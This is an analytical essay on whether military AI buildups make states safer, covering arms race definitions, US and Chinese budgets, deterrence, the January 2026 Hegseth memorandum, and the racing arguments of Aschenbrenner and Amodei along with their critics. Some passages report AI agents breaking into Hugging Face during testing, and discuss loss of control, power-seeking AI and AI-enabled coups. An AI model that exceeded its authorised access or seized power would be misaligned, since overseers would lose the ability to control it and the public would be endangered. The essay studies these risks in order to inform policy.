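# Does a Military AI Buildup Make a State Safer? The Assumptions Behind Arms Race Arguments

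## What a military AI buildup is and what security means here

A military AI buildup is a state's deliberate, rapid expansion of its use of artificial intelligence in weapons, intelligence, cyber operations and command. Most examples come from the United States and China. Governments usually justify a buildup by saying it will make the country safer. Judging that claim requires knowing what the systems do and what "safer" means, because a country can become less safe even as its army grows stronger.

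### What militaries use AI for

The best-known American AI programme for intelligence analysis is Project Maven. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 so that software could pick out people and objects in drone video, which had taken analysts long hours.

An older example of target recognition is the automated mode on US warships' air and missile defences. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself, because they arrive too fast for people to respond. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that countries have had such systems since at least the 1980s but have seldom used the automated modes in combat. He also recalled that Patriot air defence batteries were involved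 in friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

In the same interview he described tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine. People steer most of them by remote control, and the drones do not really work together. The Pentagon now wants to buy systems that let drones cooperate. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group absorbed an earlier programme for thousands of cheap, expendable drones, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) describes live trials with manufacturers of software for directing autonomous systems.

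Less public information is available on cyber operations. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, puts the Pentagon's cyber request for fiscal year 2027 at $20.5 billion but does not give the share for AI. Scharre expected AI to spread faster in cyber operations than on the battlefield, since an attack on a network needs no fuel or transport.

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 project, and the Joint Fires Network are used for planning and command. Both combine reports from many sensors into one picture that a commander can use to choose targets and assign weapons. MeriTalk lists both among the systems that would receive money from a $58.5 billion request for AI and joint command and control.

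### Security and relative power

Security here means a low chance of being attacked, coerced or harmed by accident. Relative power is how a state's forces compare with a rival's. The two often rise together, so people treat them as one thing, but one can rise without the other.

Suppose two states, A and B, have equal forces. Each year, each state faces a 2 percent risk that the other will attack it and a 0.5 percent risk that a collision or a misread radar track will draw it into a war neither chose, for a total of 2.5 percent. Both then automate their forces, and A does it better. B becomes more reluctant to attack, so the risk that B attacks A falls to 1 percent, while the risk that A attacks B rises to 3 percent. But because two fast, partly autonomous forces now patrol the same waters, the risk of an unintended war also rises to 3 percent for both. The total risk is now 4 percent for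 A and 6 percent for B. A is safer than B, but both are less safe than they were before automating.

The numbers are made up, and changing one can change the conclusion. If automation raises the risk of unintended war only to 1 percent, A ends with a 2 percent risk and is safer than before. Much of the dispute over military AI is therefore about quantities that nobody has measured.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives an example of the first outcome from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage. Scharre also describes a simpler case in which two states spend vast sums, end with the same balance of forces, and have less left for everything else. This loss is economic, and a state might gladly accept it if the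 spending prevented a war.

Making a rival less secure is also not obviously a mistake, a point Scharre credits to the political scientist Charles Glaser. A rival that feels vulnerable may be less inclined to attack, and the state that made it vulnerable may gain influence in its region. The rival's response, however, can then cause problems for that state.

### Deterrence, the security dilemma and nuclear stability

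Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack, either because the attack would fail or because the punishment would outweigh the gain. It depends on what the rival believes. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre was asked whether parity in military AI could bring the uneasy stability that nuclear parity did. He said that for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the key threshold is whether China's leaders think they could get away with it. AI makes such beliefs harder to get right. A military can count a rival's aircraft and tanks, but without fighting it has no good way to find out whose drone-swarm software is better, and both sides may conclude that theirs is.

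A security dilemma arises when what one state does to protect itself makes another feel threatened, so that the other arms too. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the idea its standard form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). This can happen even when neither state is aggressive. For example, a state automates its air defences because it fears a surprise attack. Its neighbour sees a force that reacts faster than its own and automates too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry.

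In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether current weapons make it easier to attack or to defend. Each side has reason to move early if attacking is easier, but if defending is easier, both can arm without frightening each other much, at least where an outsider can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The war in Ukraine gives mixed evidence on whether drones favour attack or defence. On land, Scharre told Rodriguez, drones overhead can spot troops massing for an assault, which helps to keep the front static. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Outsiders would also struggle to classify target-finding software as offensive or defensive, because it can serve either purpose and a satellite photograph will not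 show which one its owner intends.

Second-strike capability means having nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. States usually rely on submarines for this, because an enemy cannot destroy submarines it cannot find. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $16.2 billion for the new Columbia-class submarines. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) When every nuclear power has such forces and trusts them, none of them gains anything by striking first. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, whether in a crisis or to forestall a rival. A state that became able to find and destroy a rival's submarines would gain relative power but might become less secure, because the rival would then have to consider using its missiles before losing them.

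### Is "arms race" the right description?

In 2015, AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global AI arms race was close to inevitable if any major power pushed ahead. By 2020, Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, was writing of a "digital arms race with China".

Scharre's 2021 article is the best-known argument that the phrase "AI arms race" is wrong. He holds that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile or a tank, and that most of the advantage it brings a nation may come through the civilian economy. He then applies a definition that Michael Wallace, a scholar of arms races, proposed in 1979. It requires two or more states to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled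 foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in arms races above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 20 to 25. Scharre grants that the United States and China may meet the conditions about rivalry and capability, but argues that they do not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had counted about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, or 0.7 percent of the total.

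James Lewis, a fellow at the policy institute CEPA, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In earlier arms races, anyone could compare the competitors by counting battleships or warheads. In AI, the competitors are mostly companies that build for customers, and he thinks revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of who is ahead.

Scharre repeated his view on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, putting AI at about 1 percent of the US defence budget and remarking, "That's not even a priority." He was citing a Bloomberg count from a couple of years before, but the figure fit the newest budget at the time. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) gives a total request of $1.01 trillion, so the $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy came to 1.3 percent, and $9.4 billion of it was for aerial drones. Instead of an arms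 race, Scharre saw an "adoption competition" over which military learns to use the technology well.

The argument from spending has a weakness, because Wallace's test concerns the rate of growth and a share of the budget shows only size. A small item can grow abnormally fast, as the Pentagon proposed in 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", about 7 percent of a total request of $1.45 trillion. That is more than seven times the previous year's figure, though the comparison is rough because the two categories are not identical. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives the two main parts as $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would get $54.6 billion,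 up from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, which Breaking Defense calculates as an increase of 24,070 percent. The department presents both the drone money and the AI infrastructure as multi-year investments, so the single-year jump looks steeper than the spending would be. The total budget would also exceed Wallace's threshold, since Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's guide, puts its rise over fiscal 2026 at about 44 percent.

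However, almost all of the new AI money is in the part of the request that Congress is least likely to pass. The administration put the $102.5 billion into a separate $350 billion package that it hoped to move through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate approve certain spending. Republicans then lost both chambers in the November 2026 elections. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged the package likely dead. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* cites a person familiar with the planning who expected Democrats to accept only about $1 trillion in total, which would leave the budget near its fiscal 2026 level. The regular spending bills, still unsettled that month, include far less for drones. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports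 $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group, and the Senate committee's bill adds $3 billion. Even the House figure is more than four times what the group had the year before, though it is far below $54.6 billion.

The figures for China are much less reliable. China does not publish a budget for military AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in October 2021 that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it, but that estimate is too old to be a good guide to current spending. China's total announced defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, above Wallace's norm and below his threshold, though many outside analysts believe the announced budget omits some of its military spending.

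Defenders of the term "arms race" can point out that governments now use this language. The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 calls military AI a race, though the budget slides of that spring use "strategic competition" instead. Such language is fair evidence that a state is arming because its rival is, which is half of the definition. The definition also requires that the two are arming as fast as each other. Official language is no evidence of that, and the Chinese numbers that would settle it are missing. "Arms race" is therefore a plausible description of American intentions, but we don't know whether it describes what both countries are doing.

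Whether to call the buildup an "arms race" matters less than the dispute over the term suggests. Scharre accepts that there could be an arms race in the biological sense, in which rivals keep adapting to each other, as predators and prey do, and neither gains. Here, they would be competing to react faster. He thinks "security dilemma" fits the present case better, but a security dilemma can also leave both sides worse off, at any level of spending.

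The claim that building up makes a state safer combines several assumptions. It assumes that commanders can control the systems they field, and that a technical lead can last long enough to be useful. It also assumes that nuclear deterrence holds during the race, that allies and suppliers remain dependable, and that rivals would build just as much if the state held back. Some of these assumptions can be true while others are false. A state might have full control of its drones and still lose the supplier of their chips, or it might judge its rival's ambitions correctly but misjudge its own software.

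## The case for building up military AI

Advocates of a fast buildup want different things from it. The parity argument is that a state must keep up in military AI so that no rival can exploit a gap. The superiority argument is that it must have a lasting lead. The decisive-advantage argument is that the first state to build AI far more powerful than any military has today will dominate all others, so one's own side must build it first. A government can accept the parity argument without accepting the other two, though the same people often make more than one.

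### Parity: keeping up with machine speed

The parity argument is easiest to see at sea. If a missile flying just above the waves appears 25 kilometres from a warship, travelling at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 83 seconds to respond. If twenty missiles arrive together, the crew has roughly four seconds for each, and no officer can identify targets and approve shots at that rate. This is why warships have automated modes. People who make the parity argument think much of the rest of warfare is also becoming too fast for humans to approve each shot.

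The best-known version of this case comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member panel that Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) said that facing opponents who operate at machine speed without AI of one's own is "an invitation to disaster". It named cyberattacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missile attacks as threats that people could not keep up with unaided. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work added that criminals and terrorists would have such tools too, because much of the software is open-source and anyone can pair it with a commercial drone. The case for AI defences is therefore partly independent of what China does, since even a perfect agreement with Beijing would leave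 some of these attackers in place.

The argument has strengthened most in cyber operations. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) treated cyberattacks run entirely by AI as something future systems could do. By September 2026, *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) was citing a real case. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The episode supports the premise about speed, but it also weakens the assumption that the owner of such agents controls them.

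The argument is harder to extend to command. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American military staffs still follow a 200-year-old Napoleonic model and are too slow. AI could cut some decisions from days to minutes, and smaller staffs would be harder for China to disrupt with cyberattacks and long-range strikes. But unlike a ship's crew, which has no time to spare, a headquarters that takes a day to plan suffers only if its opponent can make good use of that day.

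The commission attached conditions that later advocates of speed have often dropped. It wanted autonomous weapons to be properly designed and tested, and a human commander to authorise their use. It also wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people can order the use of nuclear weapons. It recommended talks with competitors about AI in crises, since it thought unchecked use of autonomous weapons worldwide could lead to unintended escalation. It rejected a treaty banning autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commissioners expected that Russian or Chinese promises to respect such a treaty "likely would be empty ones".

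The argument about machine speed requires a state to have defences good enough that an attacker gains nothing by being faster, but it does not require the state to be ahead. The commission nevertheless wanted the United States to win, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Its case for superiority over parity depends on the claim that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". If that is right, small gaps grow, and a state that aims only to match its rival will tend to fall behind.

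### Superiority: the memorandum of January 2026

American planners tend to regard military superiority as normal. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense*, a chapter of the same report, begins by observing that the US military has been technically superior to every potential adversary since the end of the Cold War, and that China and Russia hope to offset this with AI. To planners who start from this view, aiming for a lead looks like keeping an advantage the US already has. A state that aims only to equal a rival may also fall short without knowing it, because the rival's software is so hard to judge.

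The clearest official statement of the superiority argument is a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He cites President Trump's Executive Order 14179, which makes it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI, and orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, with seven projects to set the pace.

| Project | Purpose |
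|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pairs elite combat units with technology developers to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Builds simulations to keep the force ahead of opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turns technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years |
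| Project Grant | Replaces fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure" on opponents |
| GenAI.mil | Gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Works out how to build and deploy AI agents for the department's internal work |

Each project has a single leader who reports progress monthly, and Hegseth wanted a first demonstration within six months. He gave the other parts of the department 30 days to name at least three projects of their own to follow. The line on Project Grant is the vaguest, and it matters for security because it concerns deterrence. Its phrase "dynamic pressure" could mean anything from frequent exercises to cyber operations, which a rival would interpret very differently.

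Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He calls this "AI model parity", meaning parity between the older models on military networks and the ones anyone can buy, not parity between states. Speed of delivery becomes a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects it to count for as much as a company's past performance.

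Hegseth also targets the department's own procedures. A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of blockers includes contracting, hiring and data sharing, but also testing, evaluation and certification. Many safeguards exist only as internal policy. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain new designs, is largely internal policy too, though Hegseth does not single it out.

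His one-sentence justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to describe how well a system does what people intend, but in a bureaucracy it can also mean agreement between offices. The sentence appears in a passage headed "Speed Wins". GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the effort, as saying similarly that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

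On the technical reading, there is a serious argument for Hegseth's judgement. A military that fields systems early finds their faults in peacetime, when mistakes are cheap, and its people learn to use them. One that waits may find the same faults during a war. Suppose six more months of testing would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a war, and that losing the war would be a hundred times as bad as the failure. Waiting then carries ten times the expected harm of going ahead. But if the failure could itself bring on a disaster as bad as the lost war, the result reverses, and going ahead carries ten times the expected harm of waiting. (These numbers are invented.)

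The judgement depends on failures staying small enough to learn from. That is a fair assumption for an office assistant on GenAI.mil, but Hegseth applies the same rule to software that helps to carry out strikes, where the assumption is much harder to justify.

Some of the premises are explicit. Hegseth asserts that the United States already leads its adversaries in integrating military AI and that speed will decide the competition. He expects to draw on the "access, capabilities, investments, and insights" of allies and partners, and on the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are investing. He offers little evidence for these premises, as is normal in an order to subordinates.

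Hegseth leaves other premises unstated. He argues that delay is worse than imperfection, but not that commanders will be able to control the systems. He also does not explain how a lead in adopting AI would last, or how it would win a war against a large power. The unclassified text does not mention nuclear weapons. Because he names no rival state in it, he does not claim to know what China would do if the United States held back, or discuss an agreement. He largely assumes that AI companies will cooperate, but orders contract language that would stop them from restricting lawful military uses. A classified annex may address some of these points.

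### Decisive advantage: being first to superintelligence

Hegseth's memorandum is about using AI that companies already sell. The decisive-advantage argument concerns future systems that could do most human intellectual work, and then superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates usually treat as one: that such AI could give a superpower the means to dominate the world, that it would be good for the United States to be that power, that the United States can build the technology soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing for it remains the best policy even after rivals react.

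Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He extended existing trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AI could do any remote job, including AI research, by about 2027. Many copies of the software could then work at once on building better software, and Aschenbrenner thought vastly superhuman systems could follow within about a year. Those systems would speed up the rest of science and engineering, including weapons design. He illustrated the military result with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons routed a large Iraqi army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours.

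He thought America could lose. He argued that China could build enough computing power to compete, and that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal much of what else it needed. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling advanced AI, called the control of systems much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem", though he thought it could be solved. He used this as a reason to race, arguing that a state two years ahead can use some of that time for safety work and still finish first, while a two-month lead is too short to stop and fix a dangerous system. This is a better argument than a simple appeal to fear of China, because it gives people who worry about loss of control a reason to want a lead. But it depends on the leader slowing down when going faster looks most rewarding.

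Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where Washington has loosened export controls and approved commercial deals instead of locking the technology down. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, since he was raising an investment fund on the same thesis, as Lawfare noted in 2024.

Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain such an advantage. Military journals have also published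 support for the race. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" must win and also avert the existential risks that would still face any winner.

Most advocates say little about what a state should do with its lead. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is an exception. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would use this advantage for "robust military superiority", and would share the economic benefits with a widening group of countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Mateusz equates this with seeking world domination, which seems too strong. A coalition could draw in many countries through trade and protection without being able to compel China, so Amodei's plan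 might achieve part of its aim without a decisive advantage.

### Amodei's later position

Amodei has since proposed limits on how democracies use and build AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that they should use it only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, as The Decoder reports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models and for governments to have the power to block their release. He also warned that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and wanted courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons. This danger grows as a military buildup succeeds, because the more capable the automated force is, the fewer people a government needs to persuade before using it at home.

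The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that global coordination follow.

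Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead of China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can slow down by as much as nine months in total before China catches up, and chip restrictions may give them more time. Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead that would leave time for caution. But time used for caution can't also be used to gain military superiority, so the 2026 plan competes to some extent with the 2024 plan.

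Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" in remarks Kumari cites from Reuters. This is a brief version of the decisive-advantage argument, which implies that a state has no reason to give up any part of its lead.

### Speed as a way to shorten uncertainty

Another argument for speed applies whoever wins the race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a fast race is less dangerous than a long period before AGI arrives, when every government knows that something important is coming and none can tell how far its rivals have got. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disagrees and thinks the fast race is itself the danger.

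She builds on Jervis's security dilemma and thinks uncertainty drives it. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a shorter period of such uncertainty gives governments fewer chances to misjudge each other.

Racing faster to shorten a period of uncertainty lowers the total risk of war only if it doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. In a hypothetical case where each year of uncertainty carries a 2 percent risk of war, the total risk is about 33 percent over twenty years and 18 percent over ten, so halving the period is a large gain. But if the faster race doubles the yearly risk to 4 percent, the total risk over ten years is about 34 percent, which cancels the gain.

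Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. She pictures it as a forecasting tool that could trace the effects of sanctions or estimate whether a blockade would escalate. If rival governments ran similar simulations, they might expect the same consequences from the same move and misread each other less. Governments and companies could build their own systems and agree on common formats for testing them, so no world body would need to own a shared one.

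Her conclusion rests on two stated assumptions. The first is moderate transparency, meaning that governments can see a rival's test results, computing scale and other signs of progress. She concedes that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up may lose to one that hides, but hopes that small, verifiable steps will get around it. The second is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years off, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei believe, the period of uncertainty she wants to shorten is already much shorter. Her argument also gives little support to Hegseth's programme, parts of which are classified, because she wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and a secret national project would prolong the uncertainty.

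### The same reasoning in China

Chinese documents contain a version of the parity argument. China's 2019 defence white paper warned that the country faced the risk of technological surprise and a growing technological gap with the leading militaries. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese military thinkers foresaw a point at which human minds could no longer keep pace with automated combat. The American commission made a similar argument four years later.

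In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council also set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies the plan as the start of American fears of losing the race. But the plan covers the whole economy, and a country can want to lead an industry without wanting to dominate its rivals by force.

Beijing's response to Amodei in September 2026 focused more on China being held back. The commerce ministry dismissed his essay as a Cold War script. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party-controlled newspaper, said the essay sought to "curb China's AI development" and keep the country out of global AI governance, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had presented his proposal as a way to make restraint safe for democracies, but to Beijing it looked like a plan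 to keep China permanently behind.

A Chinese version of the decisive-advantage argument is harder to find. Mateusz, writing in early 2025, found no clear official position on whether China would seek AI that could give it such an advantage, and judged that the party was mostly interested in particular applications. The lack of a public statement is weak evidence that China has no such aim, since a government that planned to dominate the world with AI would have good reason not to announce it.

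## The case that a race makes every side less safe

Critics of the race make two separate cases. The internal critique accepts advocates' beliefs about superintelligence but argues that they are reasons not to race for it. The external critique rejects those beliefs and holds that AI will not decide wars, or that no lead in it will last. A critic can't simply add the two together, because the external critique, where it succeeds, removes part of the danger on which the internal one depends. If AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, a rival has much less reason to go to war over it.

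### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the fullest internal critique of the decisive-advantage argument. Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from the argument and ask what would follow if both were true, without defending either. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to the first state that built it, which could be true only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and could defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

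One consequence is a danger of war. If a nuclear-armed state sees a rival about to build a system that would leave it unable to retaliate, it must either accept permanent subordination or act before the rival finishes, because on the first assumption nothing could deter the system's owner afterwards. It might try cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the other side would also want to keep the war limited.

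Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing for it, and the United States would lose its main reason to race. It might hide the project, but foreign intelligence services could track the electricity use, the supply chains and the movements of leading researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that no one had time for safety work. Rivals will also keep up if they can steal the software, yet preventing the theft gives them more reason to attack.

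The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that it would be worse and more likely if the first assumption were true. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its own builders if they lost control of it. To get so far ahead of every other AI system, it would also have to improve extremely fast, perhaps by automating AI research. Methods of control that worked on one version might fail on the next, with little time to invent new ones. A race makes control harder still by drawing people and money away from research on it.

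Even if a state avoided war and kept control of its AI system, the few people in command of the system could use it against their own country.

### Would governments act as the trap predicts?

The first step, that a state falling behind might attack, is the easiest to doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but give several reasons why a rival might hold back. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may do too little damage, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop what looks like harmless activity. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very rapidly. Katzke and Futerman cite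 a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to force. This is weak evidence, because the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

The trap also assumes that both governments believe in a decisive advantage strongly enough to act on it, but attacking takes more confidence than building. A government that sees a one-in-five chance of such an advantage may think that justifies a large research programme. Its rival may look at the same evidence and think the chance is far too low to justify firing missiles at a nuclear power. The race would then continue without the war that should have made it self-defeating. The danger of war would grow as the evidence became clearer, probably late in the race, when stopping would be hardest.

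The argument does not apply to a slower transition to superintelligence, but a slower transition would remove much of the motive for racing. Katzke and Futerman reply that if military power grew gradually, rivals would see the outcome coming and could interfere early. The technology would also spread across borders, as the inventions of the Industrial Revolution did, so the leader would probably never get far enough ahead to dominate. The trap does not apply to the parity argument or to most of Hegseth's memorandum, because neither depends on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage over China.

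They also give an example that favors racing. In it, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of loss of control. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about survival would build. But the example leaves out war. If the American project also had more than about an 11 percent chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, holding back would be safer. It would be safer still if American restraint made China less likely to build.

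### What the later papers add

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, had already extended the internal critique beyond these dangers. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- An AI system with the wrong goals takes power.
- People misuse a system that works as they intended.
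- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting there first.
- Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society can't recover.
- People hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, until they can no longer take them back.

Technical work on making AI do what its users intend directly addresses only the first of these. Addressing the others requires laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build, especially in a democracy. A state could therefore win the race, keep its system under control and still suffer one of the other four.

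Advocates of racing can reasonably reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study and can use them as assistants, so faster progress may speed up safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have each generation of systems for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so they will have learned less by the time any given level of capability arrives. This answer is weaker if AI does most of the safety research, because faster machines could make up for some of the lost time. But a race would also pressure developers to use those machines to build stronger AI instead.

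They add that much safety research consists of tests to detect when a system is becoming too dangerous. These tests have little value to a developer that is unwilling or unable to stop.

Rendall and colleagues use "triple risk" to mean losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. Losing the race gets less attention than the other two, but a state that starts a race may prompt a rival to speed up and win. They also dispute Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would give the United States time for safety work. He assumed that China would not attack first, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable losses. He also assumed that the American government would want to use its lead for safety work, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration. A different president could want to do so, but the objection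 about China would remain.

"Superintelligence Strategy," a 2025 paper co-written by Eric Schmidt, warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. Four years earlier, a commission Schmidt chaired had urged the United States to win the competition in AI.

Rendall and colleagues recommend safety research instead of a race. A country could do some of this research alone and give away the results, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike these locks, which do not make a warhead more powerful, a method that makes AI follow orders reliably could also make it a better weapon, so governments may keep some of these methods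 secret.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and think restraint makes a rival less likely to race. Much of their argument therefore depends on how rivals would respond.

### The concentration of power at home

A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its own country's army, police and intelligence services. Its power would belong to whoever gave it instructions, whether that was a company, a government agency or the head of a project. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the Manhattan trap argument, applies this to the US Constitution. James Madison wanted each branch of government to be able to resist the others. But if an agency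 controlled such a system, no other part of the state could compel it, so courts couldn't enforce rulings against it and Congress couldn't oversee it.

AI well short of superintelligence might be enough for a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks could make dictators less dependent on them. The most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and the danger would exist even in established democracies. This part of the critique therefore applies to an ordinary military buildup in a way that the rest of the trap does not. Amodei's concern about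 drone armies that obey unlawful orders is an example.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that foreign hackers could take control of an automated army. Most attacks only destroy an army's weapons, but a cyberattack could give the attacker control of them. The same weakness could thus expose a state to both its own leaders and its enemies.

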